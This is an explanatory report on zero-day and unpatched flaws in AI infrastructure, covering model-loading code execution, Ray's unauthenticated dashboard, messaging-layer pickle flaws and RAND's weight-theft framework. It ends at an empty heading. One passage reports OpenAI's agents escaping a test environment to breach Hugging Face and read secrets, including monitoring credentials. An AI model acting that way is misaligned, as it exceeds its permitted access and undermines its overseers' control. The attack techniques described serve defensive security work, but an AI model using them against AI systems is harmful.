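# Zero-day vulnerabilities and unpatched known flaws in AI infrastructure

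## How a software flaw lets an outsider run code on AI systems

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that organisations use to train AI models and serve them to users. Most of it is ordinary computing equipment with many specialised processors (GPUs), plus a lot of software, ranging in age from about a year to several decades. All software has defects, and a few of them let an outsider take over the machine it runs on.

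A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainer does not know about, so nobody has written a fix. A known unpatched flaw, or n-day, has a public fix that the operator of a particular system has not yet installed. The difference matters a lot for defence, but what happens on the machine is much the same once an attacker exploits either kind.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a server that answers questions with an AI model. Each request contains the name of the model the user wants, followed by the question. As a shortcut, the programmer wrote the server to load the model by pasting that name into a command and passing it to the operating system. This works for ordinary names, but the operating system doesn't distinguish the programmer's part of the command from the user's. If someone sends a name that contains a command of its own, the operating system runs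 that command too.

The shortcut is a vulnerability, a defect in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. The specially written request is an exploit. The result is remote code execution, in which the machine runs the attacker's instructions without the attacker being near it. A patch would make a small change to the program so that it checks the name against a list of available models and rejects anything else. If the company cannot install the patch today, it can put the server behind a firewall so that only employees can reach it. This is called a mitigation. The defect remains, and anyone who gets inside the firewall can use it.

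The damage an attacker can do depends on the program's privileges, which are what the operating system permits it to do. Every program runs under an account, and the attacker's code gets that account's permissions. If the account can only read the model files, the attacker can only read those files, but if the program runs as root, the administrator account on Linux, the attacker can read and change everything on the machine.

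The example is realistic. NVIDIA's Triton is a popular inference server, a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. A record in GCVE's public vulnerability database (2025) describes a flaw in Triton that lets an attacker run code by manipulating the model name field.

### The layers of an AI lab's software

Perhaps half a dozen layers of software sit between the hardware and the person typing into a chat window. Outsiders can send input directly to some of these layers, but can reach the others only through code already running on the machine.

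The bottom layer is the operating system, usually Linux, and the driver that lets programs use the GPUs. An attacker normally reaches this layer through the software above it, by running code in an account with few privileges and then exploiting a flaw in the driver or the core of the operating system to become root. This lets the attacker read everything on the machine, including any model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a driver update that changes how the GPU does arithmetic can alter both the course of training and the outputs of a finished model. Someone who controlled the driver could presumably do this on purpose, though doing it precisely seems hard.

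Two kinds of software run above the operating system: containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and a scheduler such as Kubernetes or Slurm, which decides which machine in a cluster runs each job. A lab that runs only its own containers takes in little from outsiders at this layer, apart from the ready-made base images it downloads. A cloud provider, by contrast, runs whole containers supplied by its customers, and only the isolation between containers keeps those customers apart. That isolation can fail. *NVIDIAScape*, by the research team at the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in an NVIDIA toolkit that could let a malicious container gain root access to the host machine. An attacker who controls the scheduler gains computing power in bulk, because they can start jobs across the cluster.

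A training framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, is the library of code that trains the model. It doesn't need to answer requests from the internet, but attackers can reach it through the files it reads, many of which come from elsewhere. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes workflows in which a user uploads an adapter (a small add-on that modifies a model) or points the software to a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) on a remote server. In LlamaFactory, a popular tool for further training existing models, a user could supply a file path that led to unsafe loading code and allowed remote code execution. An attacker who runs code inside a training job can often read the training data. If the job can also write to the model's weights, as training jobs generally must, the attacker can change what the model does.

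When a lab sells access to its models, its inference server has to answer requests from strangers. The server also keeps the weights in memory and handles many users' prompts. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers exploited a known remote-code-execution flaw in an old version of vLLM, another inference server. They replaced the function that looks up which stretch of GPU memory belongs to which request with one that always returned the first request's memory, whoever was asking. This broke the separation between users' data without stealing weights or crashing anything.

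Many other services now run alongside the inference server. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists web consoles for building workflows, stores of data and experiment records, and gateways that route requests to many model providers through a single address. Much of this software is new, changes quickly and runs outside hardened production environments. It also tends to hold API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another. An attacker can use the keys to run up bills, or use the addresses stored with them to map the organisation's other AI systems.

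Sometimes an outsider can run code on an AI system without exploiting a programming error. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoy servers that record attacks, traces the problem to developers' habit of assuming a trusted network and leaving operators to provide it. Ray, a system for spreading work over a cluster, has a dashboard that by design requires no password, and its documentation tells operators to rely on a firewall. Ollama, a program for running models, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network. The same paper cites a count of 320,102 language-model services that anyone on the internet could reach, many of them without authentication. That figure presumably includes many hobbyists' machines, so it is only loosely relevant to a large lab, but it does show that operators often fail to provide the firewall these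 programs rely on.

Package registries and build tools make up the next layer. A registry is a store from which programmers download other people's code. Build tools turn code into finished programs and install them on the lab's machines. Outsiders' input reaches this layer through ordinary open-source packages. Build systems deserve more worry than they usually get, because they hold credentials for the production clusters and for the stores of packages, containers and models. A single build system may produce container images, export model checkpoints and deploy the serving configuration, so one break-in can affect data, training and serving together. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library, as a case where this happened.

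Finally, employees' own machines take in more from outsiders than almost anything else at a lab, including e-mail, web pages, attachments and downloaded tools. A laptop probably holds its owner's login sessions, and often source code, though it is unlikely to hold the weights of a large model.

Flaws are common in all of these layers. *Here is a GIFT* surveyed PyTorch, Transformers, ONNX, TensorFlow and Triton, and found that each typically has a large codebase and exploitable vulnerabilities. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* covered 688 AI infrastructure repositories and found 251 public vulnerabilities, or roughly one for every three repositories. That count is a minimum, because it includes only vulnerabilities that people have found and published, and much of the code is too new for many people to have searched it.

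### Why one flaw is often only the first step

An attacker who can run code on one machine usually has not yet reached their goal, and often does not fully control even that machine. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in the Triton server that NVIDIA has since patched. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and another feature failed to check whether a memory area named in a request was private. Together these let an outsider alter the server's internal data, which opened several routes to complete control. An attacker needed no account to start this chain from the error message, which looks like a trivial bug on its own, and could then use the captured server to attack other machines in the same network.

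An attacker can run code on a server without having full control of it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and obtained root, or full control, on at least one. They also accessed production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI's systems, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

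Stolen credentials can be more useful to an attacker than the flaw that exposed them. An attacker who logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee, and the password still works after the operator patches the flaw, until someone changes it.

The most valuable thing an attacker could steal from a frontier lab is probably its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why. Training a leading model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of this. The thief only has to learn the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and pay to run the model, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The defender's one advantage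 is that frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying something as small as a password.

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could contribute to the theft of a model's weights. Four of them consist of running unauthorised code and differ in how the attacker obtains the flaw. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even when several more steps remain. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count, but using the same flaw on a machine from which the attacker can get closer to the weights does. Judging how dangerous a flaw is to a lab therefore requires knowing where the affected machine sits in the network and what its accounts can reach.

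RAND deliberately kept the rule narrow. It left out attacks that tamper with a model without stealing it, such as poisoning its training data, though an attacker with code running in a training job might well prefer those. It also left out the theft of research ideas, but a later RAND report extends the framework to what it calls algorithmic insights and identifies 44 kinds of attack on them.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

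Defenders use CVE identifiers to make sure they are all talking about the same flaw. Each identifier consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-23316, the flaw in Triton's model-name field, and has a short public record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many organisations can assign the numbers. The software's supplier often does this, but so do open-source projects, outside researchers and national incident-response teams. The programme catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so a zero-day known only to an attacker has no number.

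Under the rules, assigners should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they may decline to if the default is well documented and widely known. Ray's passwordless dashboard comes close to that exception. A lab could therefore fix every CVE on its list and still have a service that anyone can access.

Most CVE records come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores from 9.0 are "critical". CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), though people often read the score as one. The scores that NVD supplies cover only the Base metrics, which are characteristics of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network and how much harm it can do.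 NVD does not fill in the other CVSS metrics, which cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and the circumstances of a particular organisation. When a supplier publishes no details about a flaw, NVD staff assume the worst and give it a 10.

The usual severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The record for CVE-2025-23316 also includes a separate assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which in September 2025 rated the technical impact as "total" and the exploitation as "none". This means an attacker could use the flaw to take over the whole server, but there was no known case of anyone doing so at the time.

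The urgency of a flaw also depends on whether an attacker can reach it on a given system. The container flaw that Wiz named NVIDIAScape had the same score of 9.0 for every system, but some operators had to fix it sooner than others. For a cloud provider that runs strangers' containers, it was about as urgent as flaws get. A lab that runs only its own containers had more time, since an attacker would first have needed a way to bring in a malicious one.

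Severity scores also rate each flaw separately, so they can understate the danger of a chain. Under the CVE rules, assigners consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when deciding how many to count, and the Triton chain accordingly has three CVE numbers. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported two as high severity and one as medium. Together they allowed an outsider with no account to take over the server, yet an operator who patched only critical flaws would have left all three in place.

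Even this limited information is becoming scarcer. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Its staff added scores and product details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added these details only for flaws that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely scores a flaw if the organisation that submitted it has already done so. For many flaws in AI software, the only severity score on record will now be the one given by the software's maker.

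## What separates a zero-day from a known flaw left unpatched

A flaw can start as a zero-day and later become an n-day. RAND notes that attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for months before its disclosure in 2014, but it is best known for the many systems that stayed exploitable long after a patch came out.

### The life of a flaw

A programmer introduces a flaw, usually by accident, and it reaches a system when the operator installs a version that contains it. At some point someone finds it, perhaps an attacker, an outside researcher or one of the maintainer's own staff. The maintainer learns of it, someone makes it public, the maintainer releases a patch, and the operator installs the patch. The order of these events varies. Maintainers often announce a flaw and release its patch on the same day, but sometimes a researcher publishes first,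 and some operators never install the patch.

The date a flaw is discovered and the date of its first working exploit can differ, because knowing about a flaw isn't the same as being able to use it. An attacker may have an exploit years before the maintainer learns of the flaw. In other cases, nobody has one until someone reverse-engineers the patch, and for many flaws nobody ever writes one.

The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and a given system is still vulnerable to it. It opens when the exploit first works or when the operator installs the flawed version, whichever is later. It normally closes when the operator installs the patch. Here is an example with invented numbers:

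| Day (invented) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A maintainer releases a version of an inference server that contains a flaw |
| 10 | A lab installs that version |
| 200 | An attacker finds the flaw |
| 220 | The attacker has a working exploit |
| 300 | A researcher finds the same flaw and reports it to the maintainer |
| 330 | The maintainer releases a patch and announces the flaw |
| 350 | The lab installs the patch |

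The lab's exposure window lasts 130 days, from day 220 to day 350. For the first 80 days the maintainer doesn't know about the flaw, so it is a zero-day. For the next 30 the maintainer knows but has not released a patch. The lab has a patch it could install only in the last 20 days. If it had installed the patch within hours of its release, the window would still have been 110 days.

If the attacker had not found the flaw independently but had built an exploit from the patch, finishing on day 335, the window of exposure would shrink to 15 days. A lab that installed the patch within four days would not have been exposed, while one that waited until day 500 would have been exposed for 165 days. Fast patching therefore helps much more against attackers who learn about flaws from patches than against those who find them first.

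The window measures how long attackers could have used the flaw, which may differ from how much harm they did. Perhaps nobody attacks the lab, or a firewall keeps attackers away from the server the whole time. But an attacker who got in on day 240 may still be inside on day 351, since installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

In practice, the start of exploitation is the hardest date to establish. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), a review by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes an extortion campaign against companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite. In late September 2025, executives began to receive e-mails claiming that the sender had stolen their data. Google's analysts traced the exploitation back to 9 August, more than six weeks before the e-mails and weeks before Oracle had a patch. They also found suspicious activity from as early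 as 10 July.

### Two definitions of a zero-day

RAND defines zero-days as vulnerabilities that neither the vendor nor the broad cybersecurity community has yet identified or mitigated. The "zero" is the number of days since the vendor discovered or mitigated the flaw. Google's Threat Intelligence Group uses the term for a vulnerability "maliciously exploited in the wild before a patch was made publicly available", where "in the wild" means in real attacks rather than in tests.

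Under RAND's definition, a flaw stops being a zero-day when the vendor learns of it. Google's definition depends on the flaw's history, so a flaw that qualifies remains a zero-day permanently. The 90 zero-days Google tracked in 2025 therefore still count, although all of them now have patches. The two definitions classify the most typical case the same way but differ on several others.

| Situation | Zero-day for RAND? | Zero-day for Charrier and colleagues? |
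|---|---|---|
| An attacker has found the flaw but never used it | Yes | No |
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about | Yes | Yes |
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw that the vendor knows about but hasn't patched | No | Yes |
| A researcher reports the flaw and the vendor patches it before any attack | Only until the report | No |
| Attacks began before the patch, which came out a year ago | No longer | Yes |
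| Attacks began only after the patch | No | No |

Each definition suits its purpose. RAND is interested in what an attacker might be holding, so an unused exploit matters to it as much as a used one. Google tracks what attackers have done, and it can count only what somebody has detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their totals may change as people discover past incidents.

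A complete count under RAND's definition is impossible because nobody can list the flaws that their finders keep secret. A count under Google's definition is feasible but needs careful interpretation. Several attacks on mobile phones that researchers uncovered in 2025 chained three or more flaws together, so a single attack could add three zero-days to the total. A rise in the count may therefore mean that phones have become harder to break into.

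*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) instead classes a flaw as a zero-day if it was first exploited on or before the day its CVE record was published, and as an n-day if it was first exploited later. This definition is convenient because CVE records carry a publication date, but it can give a different answer from Google's when the patch and the CVE record appear on different days. If a maintainer quietly fixes a bug and publishes the CVE record a month later, a flaw first exploited in between counts as a zero-day even though operators could already have installed the patch. If the CVE record comes out a month before the patch, a flaw first exploited during that month counts as an n-day even though operators had no patch to install.

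*An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) covers flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them or releases a patch. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) warns that sources use the terms differently. It contrasts zero-days with "one-day" vulnerabilities, which it describes as disclosed but unpatched, a description that leaves open whether a patch exists. So before comparing figures for the share of attacks that used zero-days, it's worth checking which definition each one uses.

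### RAND's four categories

RAND defines four categories of attack that run unauthorised code, ordered roughly from the easiest flaws for an attacker to acquire to the hardest. I think it is more useful for a defender to sort flaws by who can supply the fix.

If a patch exists, the operator can usually fix the flaw by installing it. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010–2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Their victims could mostly have protected themselves by installing updates. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product, the operator needs to replace it instead. The flaw may also be on a machine the operator doesn't manage. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had patched the flaw more than two years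 earlier, but LastPass's own patching process presumably didn't cover employees' home computers.

RAND's next category covers reported flaws that the vendor has patched only partly or not at all. Because the fix has to come from the vendor, an operator who installs every update on the day of its release is still vulnerable. Microsoft took months to properly patch ProxyNotShell, a pair of flaws in its Exchange e-mail server, while attackers exploited them on a large scale. The category also includes a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit that the company's first patch did not completely fix.

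Some known flaws stay unpatched because no single vendor can easily fix them. The BREACH attack exploits the way web compression interacts with web encryption. Each works as intended on its own, and preventing the attack made websites noticeably less efficient, so for years nobody patched it comprehensively. RAND's sorting isn't always consistent, though. One of its examples, a group of flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products, concerns attacks in the days after a patch came out, which seems more like a failure to install the patch.

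Whoever finds a zero-day decides whether the maintainer hears of it. The maintainer can't fix an unknown flaw except by luck, and the operator can only use defences that work without knowledge of the flaw, such as keeping the server off the internet. RAND adds that zero-day attacks are harder to detect.

The last category, direct access to zero-days at scale, describes the attacker more than the flaw. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of problem from one with two. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two, who will probably get stuck at one of the layers. An attacker with 50 can pick a flaw for each layer, including the monitoring software. Each patch removes only one flaw from the stock, and the government or group that holds the rest decides whether to disclose them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed a good deal about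 how feasible access on that scale is for different attackers.

### Three cases that fit badly

Open-source maintainers usually fix a flaw by merging a change into the project's public code, and may not publish a numbered release until days or weeks later. Until then, anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong, but operators who install only numbered releases cannot get the fix. Ray, a system for spreading work over a cluster, seems to have been in this position in late November 2023. Fixes for four flaws were already in its main code and due to appear in version 2.8.1, according to Plushcap's automated summary of an announcement by Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray.

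Under Google's definition, an attack during that gap is arguably not a zero-day attack, since the patch is public. Most operators are no safer than if the maintainer had done nothing, and perhaps less safe, because the change can help attackers find the flaw. A lab with capable engineers, however, can build the corrected code itself.

A similar gap opens when one program bundles a copy of another. In January 2024, researchers disclosed PixieFail, a set of flaws in the networking code of a widely used open-source version of UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer. An attacker on the local network could use them to run code. Many vendors had built the code into their products and each had to supply its own fix, so the flaws became public before all vendors had done so. RAND classifies PixieFail as a case of flaws without a full patch. That seems right, because correcting the original code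 doesn't protect an operator whose product still contains the old copy. The date of "the patch" can therefore differ from one product to another, which neither definition of a zero-day handles well. An operator can also easily update a library on the machine but forget the older copy inside a container.

Governments sometimes know about a flaw when the vendor does not. EternalBlue exploits a flaw in SMB, a file-sharing protocol. RAND cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the flaw years before it became public and a patch existed. Under RAND's definition, the flaw was a zero-day throughout that time, no matter how many officials knew about it. Under Google's definition, it would count only if investigators established that someone had maliciously exploited it before the patch.

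Such secrets don't always stay with one government. According to RAND, Chinese hacking groups obtained vulnerabilities from the NSA several times, and used one of them, EpMe, at least four years before its discovery. RAND also describes a Chinese law that requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before the vendor. Once the finder tells the vendor, the flaw is no longer a zero-day in RAND's strict sense, but the state can keep using it until operators install a patch. RAND's category of zero-days at scale includes flaws in this period, so RAND uses the term slightly more loosely than its definition suggests.

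### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

A maintainer may also know about a reported flaw but deny that it is one. In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to its maintainer, Anyscale. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing password check on Ray's dashboard. Users can submit jobs containing any code through the dashboard, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run whatever code they liked.

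In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale announced that it had fixed the other four bugs and explained why it had left this one alone. Ray is designed to run arbitrary code for its users, so Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and tells operators to keep untrusted machines away from it. On this view, even the four fixed bugs were not vulnerabilities. One of them let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard, but anyone who could send that request could also have submitted the code as a job. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but held off because it feared users would rely on it and neglect their network security. It still promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

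Four months later, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters through the missing check. Oligo, which sells security software, named the flaw ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Most already contained programs that mine cryptocurrency or give an attacker remote control, and many ran as root. The attackers could also reach database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. An attacker could have used the Hugging Face tokens to replace an organisation's published models with altered ones.

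Oligo's estimate that the affected computing power was worth almost a billion dollars is much weaker than its evidence of the break-ins. The estimate covers machines that attackers might have compromised and relies on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine.

The dispute made the flaw harder to notice. When a supplier contests a CVE, the record carries a "disputed" tag, and the CVE Program takes no side. Many scanning tools skip such records. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV, didn't list the flaw in March 2024, despite its severity score of 9.8. It now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

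Anyscale's argument is a coherent account of how Ray works, and an operator who followed the documentation was safe from these attacks. But Oligo found that many ready-made Ray set-ups opened the dashboard on every network interface, and that Ray's own Kubernetes deployment guide encouraged people to expose it. It is hard to put all the blame on users who copied an example. Whoever was at fault, the owners of the attacked clusters had not agreed to let strangers run code on them. Anyscale responded by calling the clusters misconfigured and releasing a tool that checks for open ports, with a warning that a clean result was no guarantee.

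Whether ShadowRay was a zero-day depends on the definition. In RAND's scheme it was a reported flaw without a patch, though an unusual one because operators could protect themselves fully with a firewall. Under a literal reading of Google's definition it was a zero-day, since attackers exploited it when no patch was public. Under the rule in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the classification depends on whether the attacks began before the CVE record appeared on 28 November 2023, which is uncertain. The first mining program that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, which would make the flaw an n-day. But an address connected with the attack had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, and if the attacks began then, the flaw was a zero-day.

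*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that Oligo identified in early November 2025 and that may have started in September 2024. Different attackers exploited the same missing check, then used Ray's own scheduler to spread their code to every machine in a cluster. To avoid attention, they used no more than about 60% of the processors' capacity. They also removed rival criminals' mining programs. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed their account on 5 November. They had moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when their new repository was taken down a week later, they replaced it the same day.

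Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, or decoy servers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the number of real victims must be much smaller. But two years after the CVE, Ray's operators still had no fixed version to upgrade to.

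On 21 November 2025, Saglam announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray could now require a token, a shared secret sent with every request, and called this "a missing layer" in Ray's security. The feature was added in version 2.52.0 but was off by default. Less than a week later, Ray received another CVE for that default (GCVE, *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888*, 2025). The original record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), is still tagged "disputed" and notes that customers can choose to use tokens. In January 2026, Toyama reported in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* that established botnets, or networks of hijacked machines, were also exploiting the flaw.

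Anyscale has since moved closer still to its critics' position. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication by default for single-machine clusters, but if no token exists, one common way of starting a cluster still gives a warning and continues without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, and according to its documentation, a cluster without a token will not start unless the operator deliberately turns authentication off.

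Anyscale hasn't abandoned its original position, and Ray's security guide still presents tokens as an addition to a controlled network, not a substitute for one. But operators can now install a version of Ray that supports tokens and turn them on. A cluster that still accepts jobs from unauthenticated users is much like any other system whose owner hasn't applied an available fix.

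## Which kinds of flaw in AI software allow code execution

Ray's missing password check is one of a small set of mistakes that keep turning up in AI software, often in independently developed projects. Some are decades old, while others come from the way people share trained models.

### Loading a model

For years, loading a trained AI model was closer in risk to installing a program than to opening a photograph, even though a model consists mostly of numbers. The risk came from pickle, a Python feature for saving complicated objects, such as a half-trained model with all its settings. Saving an object turns it into a string of bytes, and loading it turns the bytes back into an object, a step programmers call deserialization. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pickle saves an object as a short program that rebuilds it. Python runs that program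 when somebody loads the file, so whoever made the file decides what code runs.

Developers have long known that loading a model file can run code hidden in it. PyTorch now loads only the weights by default, and Hugging Face created safetensors, a file format that holds weights and a little text but no code. However, many new models have unusual designs that need custom Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, therefore has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets it run whatever code comes with a model. The setting is off by default, and many organisations have a policy of leaving it off.

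CVE-2026-4372 let a model run code even when the setting that allows this was off. Pluto Security found the flaw and describes it in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Every model comes with a configuration file that lists details such as its vocabulary size. Transformers copied every entry in this file into its own internal settings, including private ones that outsiders were not supposed to change. One of these private settings selected the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words of a text to one another. Hugging Face had recently added a feature that let this setting name a repository on its website, from which Transformers would download and run faster attention code. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's own code, and anyone who loaded the model in the ordinary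 way would run that code without seeing a warning.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers removed the private setting when it wrote a configuration file, and it ignored the public version of the setting when it read one. But nothing removed the private setting from a file someone else had written.

The flaw affected only users who had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security puts the vulnerable versions at 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is probably right, because Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change first released in version 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025.

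Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix came out, compared with about 1.7 million for the kernels package in the same period. The kernels figure is a better guide to how many systems attackers could have reached, though it is probably still too high because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that requiring kernels concentrated the risk without reducing it, because the machines with kernels installed tend to be GPU servers that hold valuable credentials. These servers are attractive targets, but the requirement meant that far fewer systems were exposed.

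Hugging Face fixed the flaw within ten days of the report, even though an automated system at huntr, a platform that pays people for finding bugs, had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, stopped copying the dangerous settings and required trust_remote_code for any attention code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. But the release notes mentioned the flaw only as "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes, and the CVE record didn't appear until 24 May, so for 81 days operators had little reason to hurry to install the patch. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

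Pluto Security cites a cruder attack to show that malicious models can reach many users. The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which contained a program that stole passwords and keys, reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Some of those downloads may not have been by real people. Victims also had to run a script by hand, whereas with CVE-2026-4372 loading the model would have been enough.

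Unit 42 found a similar problem in three other libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL created. All three passed descriptive text supplied with a model to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra would call any Python function named in the text, including functions that run arbitrary code, though the libraries' developers apparently expected the text to name only parts of a model for Hydra to build. Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this didn't protect users because the flaw was in how the libraries handled the text that came with the weights. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited these flaws.

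vLLM has had at least three flaws of this kind with 2026 CVE numbers. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), published by Croatia's computer emergency team, describes versions that loaded a model's own code without checking trust_remote_code at all. This happened while the server was starting, so the attacker didn't need to be able to send it requests. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, developers had hard-coded the setting to "on" for two families of models, which overrode the user's choice. NVD records a subtler mistake, in which a developer wrote a security check as an assertion, a kind of test that Python skips when it runs in optimised mode. The check worked on most servers and disappeared on the rest.

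These flaws recur because a setting like trust_remote_code has to guard every route from a downloaded file to running code, and developers keep adding routes to support new models. PyTorch had the same problem in April 2025, when CVE-2025-32434 let a model file run code even when the user had asked PyTorch to load only the weights. Some developers also turn the protection off themselves. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how software uses models with known security problems, found 48 loading paths where developers had explicitly enabled trust_remote_code, so an attacker wouldn't need a bypass.

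The quality of the fixes varies. Transformers now blocks two named settings, but a dangerous setting added later would not be blocked. Hydra's developers wrote a similar list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 showed that an attacker could evade it by referring to the same function under another name. NeMo's fix is stronger because it accepts only names on an approved list and also checks what each name actually refers to. Even so, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw in July 2026, this time in how NeMo reads checkpoints.

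### Messages between worker processes

A large model often doesn't fit on one GPU, so an inference server may split the work between several processes, sometimes on different machines. These processes constantly exchange messages. In 2024, researchers at Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used a function from the ZeroMQ messaging library that loaded every incoming message as a pickle without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could connect to the right network port could therefore run code on the server, without waiting for a victim to load a model.

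Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the researchers then found nearly the same code in four other model-serving systems: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Copying explains part of the overlap. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence for copying is weaker for NVIDIA's software, whose developers may have made the same convenient choice independently.

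*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* describes a flaw that recurred without being directly copied. ms-swift, a tool for further training existing models, had a version of LlamaFactory's unsafe loading flaw. LlamaFactory called the unsafe loading function directly, whereas ms-swift started a separate command that eventually called it. Dong and colleagues point out that a tool that checks only for a direct connection between user input and the unsafe function would miss the flaw in ms-swift.

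Oligo lists what each maintainer did about the messaging flaw:

| Software | Response by the maintainer |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check in May 2025 that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
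| SGLang | Released incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Released no fix |

SGLang and Sarathi-Serve therefore had flaws that had been reported but not fully patched when Oligo published its findings. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) dates that publication to November 2025. Oligo adds that flaws like these can persist without a CVE number, so an operator whose scanner looks only for CVE numbers won't find them.

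The number of servers an outsider could have attacked this way is hard to estimate. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. However, much other software uses ZeroMQ, and a well-run lab keeps the ports between its worker processes on a private network. For such a lab, the flaw matters mainly after an attacker has got in by another route and can use it to move easily between machines. This may be why assessors disagreed about the severity of Meta's version, for which The Hacker News gives scores of both 6.3 and 9.3.

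### Memory errors in native code

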